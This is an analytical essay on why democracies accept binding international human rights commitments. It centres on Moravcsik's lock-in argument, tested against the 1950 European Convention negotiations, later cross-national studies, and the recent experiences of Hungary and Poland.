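# Why democracies accept binding international constraints, and when commitments must be reciprocal

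## What a binding commitment is, and why a democracy's consent to one needs explaining

A binding international constraint is a legal obligation that a state must keep even if its current government no longer wants to. Democracies have accepted many such constraints, on trade, weapons, pollution and the treatment of their own citizens, and rejected many others. Political scientists disagree about why. The hardest agreements to explain are those that let foreign judges or inspectors examine what an elected government does within its borders, because it is not obvious what the government gains from them.

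Johanna Airey's case against Ireland shows what such an agreement can do. Airey wanted a legal separation from a husband she described as a violent alcoholic. No lawyer would take her on because she could not pay the fees, according to the Council of Europe's *Airey v. Ireland*. Ireland then offered free legal aid only in criminal cases (RTÉ, *Josie Airey wins case against Irish government*). She filed her application on 14 June 1973, and the European Court of Human Rights (1979) ruled in her favour on 9 October 1979. The judges held that she could not have represented herself, so the lack of legal aid had in effect denied her access to a court. Ireland introduced civil legal aid the following year.

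It is less clear how much of that change the ruling caused. In the appendix to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution DH (81) 8* (1981), the Irish government says it had already decided on a civil legal aid scheme by the day of the judgment. But Airey's complaint had been pending for six years by then, so the decision may have been a response to it. In any case, Ireland's parliament could have set up such a scheme at any time without judges in Strasbourg, so it is odd that an Irish government had given them the power to rule on the matter.

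### What a state agrees to

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which grades international agreements by how strongly they oblige states, how precisely they are worded and how much authority they give to third parties. Of these, obligation is what makes a constraint binding. Under a basic principle of international law, a state must perform its treaties in good faith even if its preferences change or its domestic law conflicts with a treaty. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, makes an embassy's archives inviolable, so the host government may not read them even if it wants to. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and human rights by governments on both sides of the Cold War, lacks this force, and its parties specified that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty.

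A binding obligation need not be permanent. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty Airey relied on, also allows exceptions in emergencies, but its court checks whether a government has used them properly.

For most treaties, the obligation starts with ratification, when a state formally confirms its consent to a treaty its representatives have already signed. This usually follows a vote in parliament. Governments signed the European Convention in 1950, and it came into force three years later, once enough of them had ratified it.

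Delegation means giving an independent body the authority to interpret or check an obligation. States can bind themselves tightly and delegate almost nothing. Abbott and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which is legally binding and quite precise but gives hardly any authority to a third party. By contrast, the founding treaty of the European Economic Community used fairly loose terms to prohibit agreements between firms that distort competition, and the European courts filled in much of the meaning over the years. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precise wording can be a sign of low delegation. A government that worries about what a court might do with a rule has good reason to spell the rule out.

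Airey's case depended on two kinds of delegation. Under compulsory jurisdiction, a state accepts in advance an international court's authority to hear cases against it and cannot later choose which ones to accept. Individual petition is the right of private persons to bring a complaint themselves. The European Convention originally put both into optional clauses, which bind only the parties that separately accept them. Without individual petition, Airey would have needed another government to take up her cause. Governments almost never do this, according to Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the article that has most shaped the debate over why democracies accept such courts.

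The sovereignty cost of a commitment is the freedom of action a government loses when it accepts an outside authority. Any independent judge can strike down a policy the government likes, but Moravcsik argues that a government usually loses more to a foreign judge than to a domestic one, because countries understand rights differently and an international court has to override some of those differences to keep its case law consistent. Britain is his extreme example, because it had neither a written bill of rights nor a constitutional court before international rules introduced something like both. When the Strasbourg court ruled against Britain's exclusion of homosexuals from the armed forces, the government announced at once that it would comply. Moravcsik considers some resistance to such rulings a legitimate defence of national ideals and even of democratic practice, since the court may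 be overruling laws that an elected parliament passed properly.

### Agreements about other countries and agreements about one's own

Many international agreements deal with effects that cross borders. One country's tariffs hurt another's exporters, its missiles threaten its neighbours, and its chemicals thin the ozone layer that everyone shares. It is fairly easy to see why a government would accept limits on such actions, since it gets other governments to accept limits in return. Those governments can also enforce the agreement. If a member of the World Trade Organization breaks the rules, the injured country can withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value.

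Human rights agreements mostly lack both features. Ireland's failure to pay for Airey's lawyer did not harm people in Denmark or Italy, and no foreign government had much reason to retaliate over it. Nor did Ireland benefit from the Convention by getting Denmark to treat Irish citizens better. Moravcsik therefore thinks human rights courts need a separate explanation.

The two kinds of agreement overlap somewhat. Many people in postwar Europe believed that dictatorships had caused the Second World War, and on that view, how a state governs its own people affects its neighbours' security. A government might then favour human rights rules to protect itself. But that is mainly a reason to want the rules for other countries, and it does not explain why a government would let the court rule on its own laws.

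### Three explanations

Realists assume that every government wants to keep its freedom of action, so they expect a state to accept outside supervision only if a stronger state forces it to or offers it something in return. Great powers do this out of national pride or for geopolitical advantage. Jack Donnelly, a scholar of human rights, attributes much of the Inter-American human rights system to the dominance of the United States. If realists are right, democratic great powers should support binding rules most strongly, and weaker states should be less keen.

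Ideational theorists instead explain acceptance by persuasion. They argue that governments and campaigners in long-standing democracies sincerely believe in human rights and promote them abroad, often through networks of non-governmental organisations, until other governments come to see accepting the rules as appropriate for a state. Kathryn Sikkink, for instance, links Scandinavian support for enforcing human rights to the social democratic values of Scandinavian politics. If this explanation is right, the most democratic countries should be the strongest supporters, whether or not they are powerful.

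Republican liberals explain a government's commitments by what it wants at home. A government that delegates to a court gives up some sovereignty in return for some assurance that whoever holds power later will find it harder to undo what it cares about. This assurance is valuable in a new democracy with strong enemies, but much less so in a country where nobody expects democracy to fail. Moravcsik therefore expects new democracies to be the leading supporters of compulsory rules and dictatorships to oppose them. More surprisingly, he expects established democracies to oppose them too, while still being willing to sign declarations and optional clauses.

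| Type of state | Realist prediction | Ideational prediction | Republican liberal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful established democracy | Leads support | Leads support | Accepts only declarations and optional clauses |
| Small established democracy | Resists unless a stronger state pushes it | Leads support | Accepts only declarations and optional clauses |
| New democracy | Resists unless a stronger state pushes it | Follows once others persuade it | Leads support |
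| Dictatorship | Resists unless a stronger state pushes it | Follows last, if at all | Opposes |

Many scholars combine the realist and ideational accounts: idealistic citizens decide what a powerful democracy wants, and its power then spreads the result. Both accounts expect countries like Britain and the United States to lead, and republican liberals disagree with them most plainly on this point. But British reluctance would not settle the dispute, because some analysts think great powers dislike strong human rights regimes anyway. Great powers may think they can impose human rights on others without one. Moravcsik finds little theory or evidence for this view, but it makes the small, old democracies a better test, since they have no great-power status to protect and ideational theorists expect them to be enthusiastic.

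### Where republican liberalism comes from

Republican liberalism is one strand of a broader theory that Moravcsik set out in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997). "Liberal" is a technical label here and carries no suggestion that states are kind or that trade brings peace. The theory makes three assumptions:

- The basic actors in world politics are individuals and private groups, who are on average rational and cautious about risk.
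- A state represents some of these people, never all of them equally, and gets its aims from the ones it represents.
- What a state does depends on how its aims fit with those of other states. Compatible aims allow easy coexistence and opposed aims produce conflict. Where aims partly overlap, governments have a reason to trade concessions.

Moravcsik strictly distinguishes a state's preferences, meaning what it ultimately wants, from its strategies for getting it. A country that buys more weapons because its neighbour did has changed its strategy. If it buys them because a new ruling group wants more territory, its preferences have changed, and liberal theory is meant to explain changes of this kind.

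The strands of the theory differ over where preferences come from. Suppose a country bans imported beef. A commercial liberal would look at who gains and loses from trade, and would probably point to the farmers. An ideational liberal would ask whether the public holds strong views about how farmers should raise cattle. A republican liberal would want to know whose demands the political system passes on to the government, and might find that rural districts have more seats than their population warrants. (Ideational liberalism, confusingly, is not the same as the ideational explanation of human rights treaties. It traces a state's values to its own society, whereas the ideational explanation has governments learning them from abroad.)

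In the 1997 article, republican liberalism is mostly about bias. Groups that capture a government can pass the burdens of its policies on to everyone else, and the most extreme of these is war. The 2000 article in effect adds that the people who control the state today know it may represent quite different people later.

Not everyone accepts that this is a distinct theory. In a reply to one critic, Beate Jahn, Moravcsik called his own conclusion modest and left it to later research to settle how much the theory can explain. Moravcsik (2022) also notes that nearly every theory of international relations shares one of its assumptions, that states have no world government above them.

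Republican liberalism is also different from republicanism in political philosophy. The latter often means the view, which Philip Pettit has done much to develop, that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. This is a claim about what freedom is, and someone who holds it might well approve of the Strasbourg court for keeping governments in check. Republican liberalism only tries to explain why governments agreed to the court. Moravcsik thinks the same logic covers the Concert of Europe, a nineteenth-century arrangement among the great powers that helped to stabilise autocratic regimes.

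The other idea is closer. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, argue that liberal states practise "co-binding", locking one another into institutions that constrain them all. Their main example is NATO. A traditional alliance would have been enough to face the Soviet Union, but NATO's members also set up joint force planning and international military commands, partly so that Western European states would not have to fear each other and partly to tie the United States to the continent. The European Coal and Steel Community similarly pooled the industries that Germany and its neighbours would have needed to fight another war. Deudney and Ikenberry think liberal states are especially good at co-binding because their internal structures suit institutions that limit what a state can do on its own. In their account, however, the danger comes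 from other states, rather than from whoever might take power at home, as in Moravcsik's.

Both dangers appear in the survey by Doyle and Recchia (2011), *Liberalism in International Relations*, which gives three reasons why democracies delegate more to international bodies than other states do. Elected officials use such bodies to lock in fragile policies and constitutional arrangements. Powerful democracies bind themselves to show restraint, so that other states have more reason to cooperate. Companies and campaign groups, which thrive in democracies, often lobby for cooperation too. Doyle and Recchia also observe that regime theory, the school that has studied reciprocity among states most closely, largely ignores domestic politics and so is not really liberal. Republican liberalism therefore explains what a government gains at home by accepting a binding constraint better than it explains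 what the government gets from others in return, and it helps to ask about the two separately.

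## Binding future governments: the lock-in argument

Republican liberals took the idea of binding one's successors from the study of American bureaucracy. Government agencies often have features that no business would choose, such as rigid procedures and managers whom the president cannot easily dismiss. The political scientist Terry Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) and earlier work, argues that agencies have these features because their designers expect to lose power one day.

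Moe contrasts agencies with firms. Someone who dislikes the terms a firm offers can turn down the job, but a group that loses a vote in the legislature has to live with whatever agency the winners create. The winners, however, do not own the agency. Their opponents may control the next legislature and would then have the legal right to abolish it or turn it to other uses.

The winners therefore try to insulate the agency from political control. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, lists the methods Moe describes. The winners can write the agency's mandate in great detail, staff it with professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limit political oversight and give the courts a larger role. This has a serious drawback, since the agency also becomes harder for the winners themselves to control.

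In the United States, the difficulty of passing laws does much to insulate agencies. A bill to abolish an agency can fail at many points, so even a fairly weak coalition can block it, including one that did not create the agency. Courts can also protect agencies. After Franklin Roosevelt fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission left over from the previous administration, the Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that presidents could not remove the heads of such agencies for political reasons. But insulation often fails. More than half of the agencies that the United States created after 1946 and listed in its official government manual were gone by 1997, and political turnover was one of the main causes.

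Parliamentary systems offer even less protection, because a new majority can usually repeal whatever the last one passed. Moe therefore thinks that insulating an agency by statute does not work there.

### When rivals need no lock

De Figueiredo objects that Moe treats political uncertainty as if it were the same everywhere. In his model, two groups compete for power repeatedly. The winner of each round puts its own programme in place and decides whether to scrap the other side's. A group gets 1 if only its own programme is running, 0 if only its rival's is, and β (between 0 and 1) if both are. Groups care somewhat less about later rounds, so the model multiplies payoffs by δ for each round of delay. If either group scraps the other's programme, each scraps the other's whenever it wins from then on.

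Let γ be a group's chance of winning any given round. It will leave its rival's programme alone if

β ≥ 1 − δ + δγ

With δ at 0.9, a group that wins half the time will show restraint as long as β is at least 0.55. A group that wins nine rounds in ten will do so only if β is at least 0.91, because it has little to fear from retaliation. Restraint is easiest when elections are close, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Moe's argument. When de Figueiredo allows the groups to insulate their programmes and one side is the clear favourite, only the weaker side insulates. Moe's own examples fit this quite well. Environmentalists, for instance, had rarely held power before the Environmental Protection Agency was created, and had little reason to expect to keep it.

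Ordinary political rivals may thus not need a lock, because each expects the other to have another turn in power. This no longer works if one side plans to abolish free elections once it wins. A democratic government facing such opponents has much more reason to seek outside protection.

### From agencies to treaties

Moravcsik applies Moe's reasoning to this situation. The current winners are democrats, those who might replace them are military officers, communists, fascists or religious fundamentalists, and the independent body is an international court. By letting foreign judges interpret its citizens' rights, a government hopes to restrain a later dictatorship, or a later elected government that tries to subvert democracy, as happened in Italy and Germany between the wars.

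Treaties have some advantages over domestic insulation. A simple majority can generally ratify a treaty, whereas constitutional amendments typically need a supermajority. A later majority can repeal its own country's statutes and, if it is large enough, replace the constitution, but it cannot change a treaty without the other parties' consent. If they refuse, it has to break the treaty or leave it. Treaties should be especially useful in parliamentary systems, where statutes give little protection.

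A government gives up some sovereignty to bind its successors, and domestic institutions can limit governments in a similar way. Moravcsik cites the American federal courts, which obstructed reforms favoured by Congress during the sixty years before the New Deal.

### The choice as an inequality

Moravcsik weighs this cost against the value of greater political stability in words only. In symbols, a government should accept a binding commitment if

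p × c × L > S

Here p is the chance that a hostile government comes to power, c is the chance that the commitment stops it from doing the damage, L is the loss this would avoid, and S is the sovereignty cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.25, L is 100 and S is 2. A new democracy that sees a 20% chance of a hostile successor gains 0.20 × 0.25 × 100 = 5, which is more than 2, so it accepts. An established democracy that puts the chance at 1% gains only 0.25 and refuses, even though it may value democracy just as highly and the court would be just as effective there. With these numbers, a government should accept whenever p, the chance of a hostile successor, is above 8%.

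The example gives both countries the same sovereignty cost, as Moravcsik does for simplicity. He also suggests that the costs may differ, because the longer a democracy lasts, the more attached its citizens may become to its distinctive institutions, and the further these may drift from what an international court would consider normal. Established democracies would then have a higher S as well as a lower p, so they would be even more likely to refuse. But the theory would also be harder to test, since a government might refuse because it is sure of its future or because it has more to lose from foreign judges.

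Dictatorships refuse for a different reason. A dictator may well fear a hostile successor, but a human rights court will not stop democrats from taking over, so c is zero and the commitment has no value to him. S is very large, because his opponents could use the court against him whenever he jailed one of them. Support for binding commitments, plotted against how secure a country's democracy is, should therefore form an inverted U, with new democracies at the top.

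Governments halfway to democracy should be on the left side of this curve. A government that still depends on its army or on emergency powers risks too much by accepting a court that might take them away. Moravcsik gave Greece in the late 1940s and Russia in 2000 as examples of states likely to be sceptical. Russia fits this prediction poorly, because it had ratified the European Convention in 1998 and accepted the Strasbourg court's authority. It may have done so because it wanted membership of the Council of Europe, which required new members to join the Convention. By the time the Council expelled Russia in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a quarter of a century of Strasbourg rulings had not locked in Russian democracy.

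### Locks for dictators

Dictators have no use for human rights courts, but they can gain a lot from international bodies that protect them against domestic enemies, as the monarchs of the Concert of Europe did. The Holy Alliance, formed by conservative monarchies after the Napoleonic Wars, tried to stop the spread of liberalism and nationalism among its members and beyond. Communist parties later cooperated through the Comintern, an international organisation run from Moscow. Eastern European governments that doubted their legitimacy also had a domestic reason to support the Warsaw Pact.

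Moravcsik expects commitments of this kind under three conditions: a government fears political change at home, foreign governments broadly agree with its position, and international cooperation gives people at home a reason to keep its policies. The policies need not be liberal, or even concern the form of government. He thinks these conditions also help explain why Mexico's leaders, who wanted to protect their economic reforms, joined the North American Free Trade Agreement.

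But the illiberal arrangements could rely on soldiers. When a reforming government in Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet troops overthrew it. The Strasbourg court has no troops, so a democracy that relies on it needs another way to restrain a hostile government.

### How a treaty might stop a hostile government

A lot depends on whether there is one. If c in the invented example were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the new democracy would gain only 1 and should also refuse.

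Moravcsik (1998), in *Explaining the Emergence of Human Rights Regimes*, argues that a treaty helps rally opposition to violations by making them more visible and giving them more symbolic weight, at home and abroad. If a government sacks judges who rule against it, the opposition will say that democracy is in danger, but oppositions say this fairly often, and most voters cannot easily tell when it is true. A foreign court with no stake in the next election is more believable. If it finds a violation, domestic judges can cite the ruling, opposition parties can campaign on it, and civil servants have better grounds for refusing to cooperate. Most of the European Convention's negotiators seem to have expected it to work this way, by helping domestic institutions rather than through foreign intervention.

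Lock-in can work even if no other country is bound. Moravcsik observes that the signal's value in one country does not seem to depend on whether others have accepted enforcement. So a government that wants lock-in has a reason to commit itself without demanding anything in return.

The obvious objection is that a government able to break a constitution can also break a treaty. The Greek colonels, for example, seized power in 1967, took Greece out of the Council of Europe in 1969 when it was about to suspend the country, and ruled until 1974. An average value of c may also be misleading, because the successors whom democrats fear most are probably the ones who care least about foreign judges, and because hardly anyone is left to hear the signal once they have closed the newspapers and banned the opposition.

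I think the objection is much weaker against governments that win elections and then gradually weaken democracy, mostly through legislation.

Such governments still need votes, and they usually leave some courts and newspapers alone. They can also claim that everything they do is legal, but that is harder to maintain once an international court has ruled otherwise. The lock doesn't have to be very reliable, either. In the invented example, the new democracy should accept as long as c is above 0.10.

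### Hungary and Poland

Hungary and Poland joined the Council of Europe and later the European Union as new democracies, and both then elected governments that began weakening the courts. This is close to the situation lock-in is supposed to guard against.

Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 with a two-thirds majority, enough to replace the constitution. His government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in 2012, and Hungary changed the law, but many of the judges never got their old posts back. The government also cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, who had criticised its reforms. The European Court of Human Rights found in his favour in 2016, more than four years after he lost the position, but he did not get it back.

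In Poland, the Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023 without enough votes to amend the constitution. In 2018 it tried to remove Supreme Court judges by lowering their retirement age. The EU Court of Justice ordered it to stop, and Poland reinstated the judges within months. But when the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that an unlawfully appointed judge had sat on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the Tribunal declared that the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, as applied to the Tribunal itself, was incompatible with the Polish constitution.

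International courts thus reversed some measures and mostly slowed or embarrassed the governments behind others. Some of this effect came from financial pressure, since the EU can seek fines and withheld large sums from Hungary and Poland. That pressure was foreign, so its effect is little evidence of whether a court's signal is enough by itself. The EU could not impose its most severe penalty, suspending a member's voting rights, because all the other members had to agree and the two countries protected each other.

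Voters eventually removed both governments, Poland's in October 2023 and Hungary's on 12 April 2026. Népszava's *Taking Stock* (2026) describes how Orbán's system gradually dismantled institutional constraints while Hungary stayed in the EU and NATO, and how his government came to portray the EU as an enemy. Membership may have helped keep elections competitive enough for him to lose, but he may have lost for other reasons, and nobody knows how Hungary would have developed outside the EU. It is clearer that the treaties did not prevent sixteen years of erosion. Illiberal governments can also insulate their creations, which is consistent with Moe's argument. In Poland, presidents allied with Law and Justice have obstructed the new government's attempts to undo the changes to the courts.

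Orbán did try to leave one international court, the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. He announced the withdrawal in April 2025 during a visit by Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, for whom the court had issued an arrest warrant. Hungary's parliament approved the withdrawal the following month, according to 24 Chasa's *Унгария остава в Международния наказателен съд* (2026). Orbán had made clear before the visit that Hungary would ignore the warrant, although it was still a member and obliged to enforce it.

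However, withdrawal required a year's notice. Hungary notified the court in June 2025, so its membership would have ended on 2 June 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*, 2026). Orbán lost the election before then, and his successor, Péter Magyar, cancelled the withdrawal in time. The new government ordered a bill to repeal the 2025 withdrawal law and told the foreign minister to revoke the notice (Știrile ProTV, *Peter Magyar repară stricăciunile lui Viktor Orban*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026), published two weeks after the deadline, confirms the reversal.

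The treaty delayed Hungary's withdrawal from the court by a year, which gave voters time to replace Orbán first, although it did not make him arrest anyone. Ordinary legislation would not have imposed that delay. The outcome was partly luck, because if Hungary had sent its notice three months earlier, it would have left the court before the election.

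## The test: who wanted a binding human rights court in postwar Europe

If governments accept human rights courts in order to bind their successors, the newest democracies should have asked for the Strasbourg court and the oldest resisted it. Moravcsik tested this prediction against the negotiations of 1949 and 1950, when governments were deciding how strong a court to create.

The talks began in the Council of Europe's Consultative Assembly, made up of politicians from the member countries. In September 1949 its legal committee, under the French politician Pierre-Henri Teitgen, recommended an organisation to protect human rights in Europe. Government officials then worked on a treaty through the first half of 1950 and had to settle whether every member must accept compulsory jurisdiction and individual petition. Moravcsik counts a government as a supporter of enforcement only if it wanted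 both to be mandatory, because he thinks a court needs both to be effective.

He also measured how secure each democracy was, using the length of unbroken democratic rule because the usual indices measure how democratic a country is, not how long people expect it to stay that way. Established democracies had been continuously democratic since before 1920, and new democracies since some date between 1920 and 1950. An undemocratic regime set up at home counted as a break, but foreign occupation did not, so Norway was an established democracy and France, because of the Vichy regime, was a new one. He treated neither Greece nor Turkey as a stable democracy, because Greece had only just ended a civil war and Turkey's army limited its elected governments.

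| Type of state | Wanted both provisions to be mandatory | Opposed one or both |
|---|---|---|
| New democracy | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Established democracy | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Not yet a stable democracy | None | Greece, Turkey |

All six new democracies favoured enforcement. Of the seven established ones, only Belgium did, and it had sided with the others until late in the talks. Luxembourg is a slightly doubtful case among the six that did not, because it abstained on some of the proposals.

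The evidence counts against both rival explanations. Britain, the strongest power in the negotiations, opposed enforcement, and the United States took no part. Moravcsik found no sign that any government threatened or paid another to accept the court. The Scandinavian countries did not lead the effort, although ideational theorists would expect them to. Governments' positions hardly changed during the talks, so persuasion can have had little effect.

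The supporters' arguments also fit the lock-in argument. Teitgen asked the Assembly whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist politician whom Fascists killed in 1924. Benvenuti, an Italian delegate, argued that countries where democracy was not yet firmly established particularly needed to guard against totalitarian movements. Communism worried the delegates as much as fascism did, and the French Communist Party was then winning more votes than any other party in France.

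### Britain's reasons for refusing

Britain is the best-documented case, and its Labour government does not seem to have feared that the court would find much wrong there. In a 1950 paper, the Foreign Office told the Cabinet that the Convention matched existing British law except in a few trivial cases. Ministers had some larger worries. For example, Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was concerned that the treaty might stop government inspectors from entering private homes. The drafters dealt with most of these worries by narrowing the text.

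The remaining objections were vague or fairly minor. The Lord Chancellor, William Jowitt, complained that a future government would be unable to detain people without trial in an emergency, and that judges would be unable to jail litigants who threw eggs at them. A ministerial brief predicted lawsuits from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". The government also opposed a clause on free elections, apparently because it thought someone might use the clause to challenge the British voting system.

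Moravcsik argues that these objections mattered only because ministers saw no benefit from a court that outweighed them. French politicians also had laws they did not want foreign judges to overturn, but they could imagine the Communists winning an election. In Britain, extremists were so weak that officials hardly considered that they might come to power, and thought of them mainly as people who might sue the government.

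The Cabinet still did not want to reject the Convention outright. It hoped to strengthen democracy on the Continent against communism, and the Foreign Office thought it would be almost indefensible to stay out of a treaty that nearly every other member accepted. So Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the British delegation to have both provisions made optional, and Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told it to veto mandatory petition even if no other country agreed. Both provisions became optional, and the Cabinet then approved the treaty unanimously. Ministers realised that a later government might come under pressure to accept the court, and they sought a right to withdraw at six months' notice.

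This outcome suited nearly everyone, as one can see from the rankings that Moravcsik and Evrigenis (2003), in *Britain and the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Regime*, ascribe to the two sides. Here 1 is the outcome a government likes best:

| Outcome | Typical established democracy | Britain in the late 1940s | New democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other country is bound | 1 | 1 | 3 |
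| Both are bound | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither is bound | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Only its own government is bound | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Given these rankings, an established democracy does better by staying out whatever the other country does, and a new democracy does better by joining. Optional clauses let each make its preferred choice. Without them, a typical established democracy would have joined so that the court could exist, but Britain would have preferred no court.

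The main archival history of British policy, Brian Simpson's *Human Rights and the End of Empire* (2001), supports this account with some reservations. Simpson finds the republican liberal explanation "broadly convincing", according to Moravcsik and Evrigenis, but gives more weight to personalities and to quarrels between ministries. The Foreign Office promoted human rights treaties, while the Home Office and the Colonial Office resisted them. Moravcsik and Evrigenis reply that this split is to be expected, because the Foreign Office dealt with foreign governments and saw only the treaties' benefits, while the other two ran prisons and police forces and would have borne the burdens.

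Simpson also thinks British politicians would most probably never have ratified the Convention if they had foreseen how far it would reach into domestic affairs, and this point is harder to answer. Within a few years, in 1956, Greece brought a complaint about British conduct in Cyprus, and officials wondered how they had come to commit themselves. So a government may accept a constraint because it underestimates how much sovereignty it will lose, even if it gains nothing at home.

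### How much thirteen democracies can show

The sample is small, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seven supporters were drawn at random from the thirteen democracies, they would include all six new democracies only about once in 245 draws. The bigger problem is that the pattern depends heavily on a few coding decisions.

Ireland and Iceland are the most questionable cases. Ireland had been a democracy since independence in 1922, and in 1932 the winners of its civil war handed power to the losers after an election. Iceland had an elected parliament and home rule for decades before it became a republic in 1944. They were young states, but neither was recovering from a dictatorship. If both count as established, the chance of a result this neat rises to about one in 20. If France also counts as established, because Vichy interrupted seventy years of republican government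 for only four, the chance is about one in eight.

The theory may still hold for Iceland, where a party close to Moscow was winning about a fifth of the vote. Ireland may have had another motive. Its delegates used the Council of Europe to protest against British rule in Northern Ireland, and a court that individuals could petition might have helped that effort.

West Germany and Austria are also difficult cases, because a government risks less by favouring a strong court when its own vote will not help create it. West Germany had no vote in the negotiations, and Austria did not join the Council of Europe until 1956.

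Moravcsik does deal well with several other explanations. Fear of complaints from colonial subjects does not explain the split, because France and Belgium had large empires and supported enforcement, while the Scandinavian opponents had few such complaints to fear. A tradition of parliamentary sovereignty, which might have made countries wary of judges, does not explain it either, because France, Italy and Ireland had that tradition and supported the court. Nor does German invasion during the war, since the French and Belgians wanted a strong court afterward and the Dutch, Danes and Norwegians did not.

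His measure of support is more open to criticism. Hill, in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, points out that favouring a strong court in a negotiation is not the same as accepting one. Under the Convention, each government could choose whether and when to accept the court's jurisdiction. Denmark accepted it in 1953, the Netherlands in 1954 and Luxembourg in 1958, although all three had opposed making it compulsory. Italy waited until 1973 and France until 1974, after even Britain had accepted.

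This is a problem for the lock-in argument, because France and Italy, which had large Communist parties, were its best examples. A government that wanted to bind its successors should have accepted the court at once. The French Fourth Republic fell in 1958, during a revolt over Algeria, without having accepted it. Perhaps the war in Algeria had made French governments unwilling to submit to foreign judges, or perhaps French support in 1950 owed more to Teitgen and his allies than to any settled national policy. In either case, the positions governments took in 1950 are better evidence of what they thought a court was for than of what they were prepared to do.

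### Do the findings travel?

Later researchers have looked for lock-in across many more countries. In *Why Commit?*, Simmons studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that covers much the same rights as the European Convention. She scored each country from 0 to 6 for each year from 1976. Signing the treaty earns one point and ratifying it earns two. Accepting extras, such as a procedure for individual complaints or a protocol against the death penalty, earns more.

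Simmons then used an ordered probit model, which estimates how each characteristic of a country changes its chance of being in a higher category. Her main model covers 2,510 country-years, each representing one country in one year. Compared with non-democracies, countries that had been democratic since the First World War had a coefficient of 1.39, while democracies with an unstable past had a coefficient of only 0.378. These coefficients show direction and relative strength, not percentages. If lock-in were at work, the unstable democracies should have had the larger coefficient.

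She also looked for evidence for the lock-in argument in other ways. Countries whose political systems had changed a lot were not clearly more committed when they were democratic, and neither were countries that had become more democratic in the previous five years. When she ran the main model on five other UN human rights treaties, only the convention against torture fitted the argument, and by a small margin (0.657 against 0.551).

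For all six treaties, a country's commitment rose with the average commitment in its region. Simmons takes this as evidence of socialisation: governments do what their neighbours do because they come to regard it as normal or because they care about their reputation. Aid and loans from the International Monetary Fund made no difference, so bribery is an unlikely explanation. But neighbours also resemble one another in ways a model may miss, and Simmons acknowledges that she cannot tell from her data whether governments had changed their minds or were protecting their image.

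Simmons also finds that left-wing governments committed themselves more than others, and that countries with British-style common law, in which judges develop much of the law through precedent, committed themselves less. She suggests that treaties fit badly into common-law systems and that this may explain Britain's resistance. Common law does not explain the rest of the pattern in 1950. Ireland has it and favoured the court, while Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands do not have it and opposed the court.

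UN treaties are a poor test of lock-in because they do little to bind future governments. The committee that oversees the Covenant can only make recommendations, which a dictator can ignore with few consequences. A new democracy that wants to constrain a future military government therefore gains little by ratifying such a treaty, and an established democracy gives up little. Simmons's results count against lock-in as a general explanation of human rights treaties, but they are much weaker evidence about courts.

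### Counting memberships and counting courts

Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006), in *Democratization and International Organizations*, look beyond human rights to international organisations in general. They argue that democratising countries join these organisations because their leaders struggle to make credible promises. During a transition, a leader often has good reasons to roll back reforms and stay in power, and voters know it. On this view, leaders join to convince people that they will restrain themselves, whereas Moravcsik's governments want to restrain future governments. Using data from 1965 to 2000, Mansfield and Pevehouse found that democratising countries join more organisations than other countries.

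However, they counted organisations of every kind, including some in which membership seems unlikely to restrain a coup. Hill notes that their data include the International Office of Epizootics, which deals with animal diseases, and a school for hydraulic engineers.

Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2015) narrowed the question to organisations with some human rights programme and graded them by how much they demand of their members. They argue that a sincere reformer should prefer an institution that strictly limits its sovereignty, partly because an insincere reformer would not accept those limits, so accepting them makes the promise more believable. Their measure is closer to the theory, but Hill still thinks it is too broad, because it counts NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, as human rights organisations alongside the Strasbourg court.

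Hill's own solution was to study only the decision to accept the jurisdiction of a human rights court. He covered 41 members of the Council of Europe from 1950 to 1998 and 29 members of the Organization of American States from 1969 to 2004. In the Americas, the court is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction is still optional. Each country leaves the data once it accepts jurisdiction, which gives 773 country-years for Europe and 686 for the Americas.

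He estimated the yearly chance of acceptance with a logistic model. If D is a country's democracy score, the relevant part is

log-odds of acceptance = a + b₁D + b₂D² + other factors

The other factors include civil war, common law and the passage of time. If b₂ is negative, the chance of acceptance can rise with democracy and then fall, which is the inverted U that republican liberals predict. Hill also tested whether countries were more likely to accept after their democracy scores rose. Because democracy can't be measured exactly, he ran every model ten times with slightly different scores.

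In the Americas, the results fit the theory well. The estimate of b₂ was negative, and in nine of the ten runs its 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, lay entirely below zero. Countries were also more likely to accept the court if they had become more democratic over the previous two to five years. Uruguay accepted it about seven weeks after its first elected president in twelve years took office. Chile did so five months after Pinochet left office, and Argentina about nine months after its military government ended.

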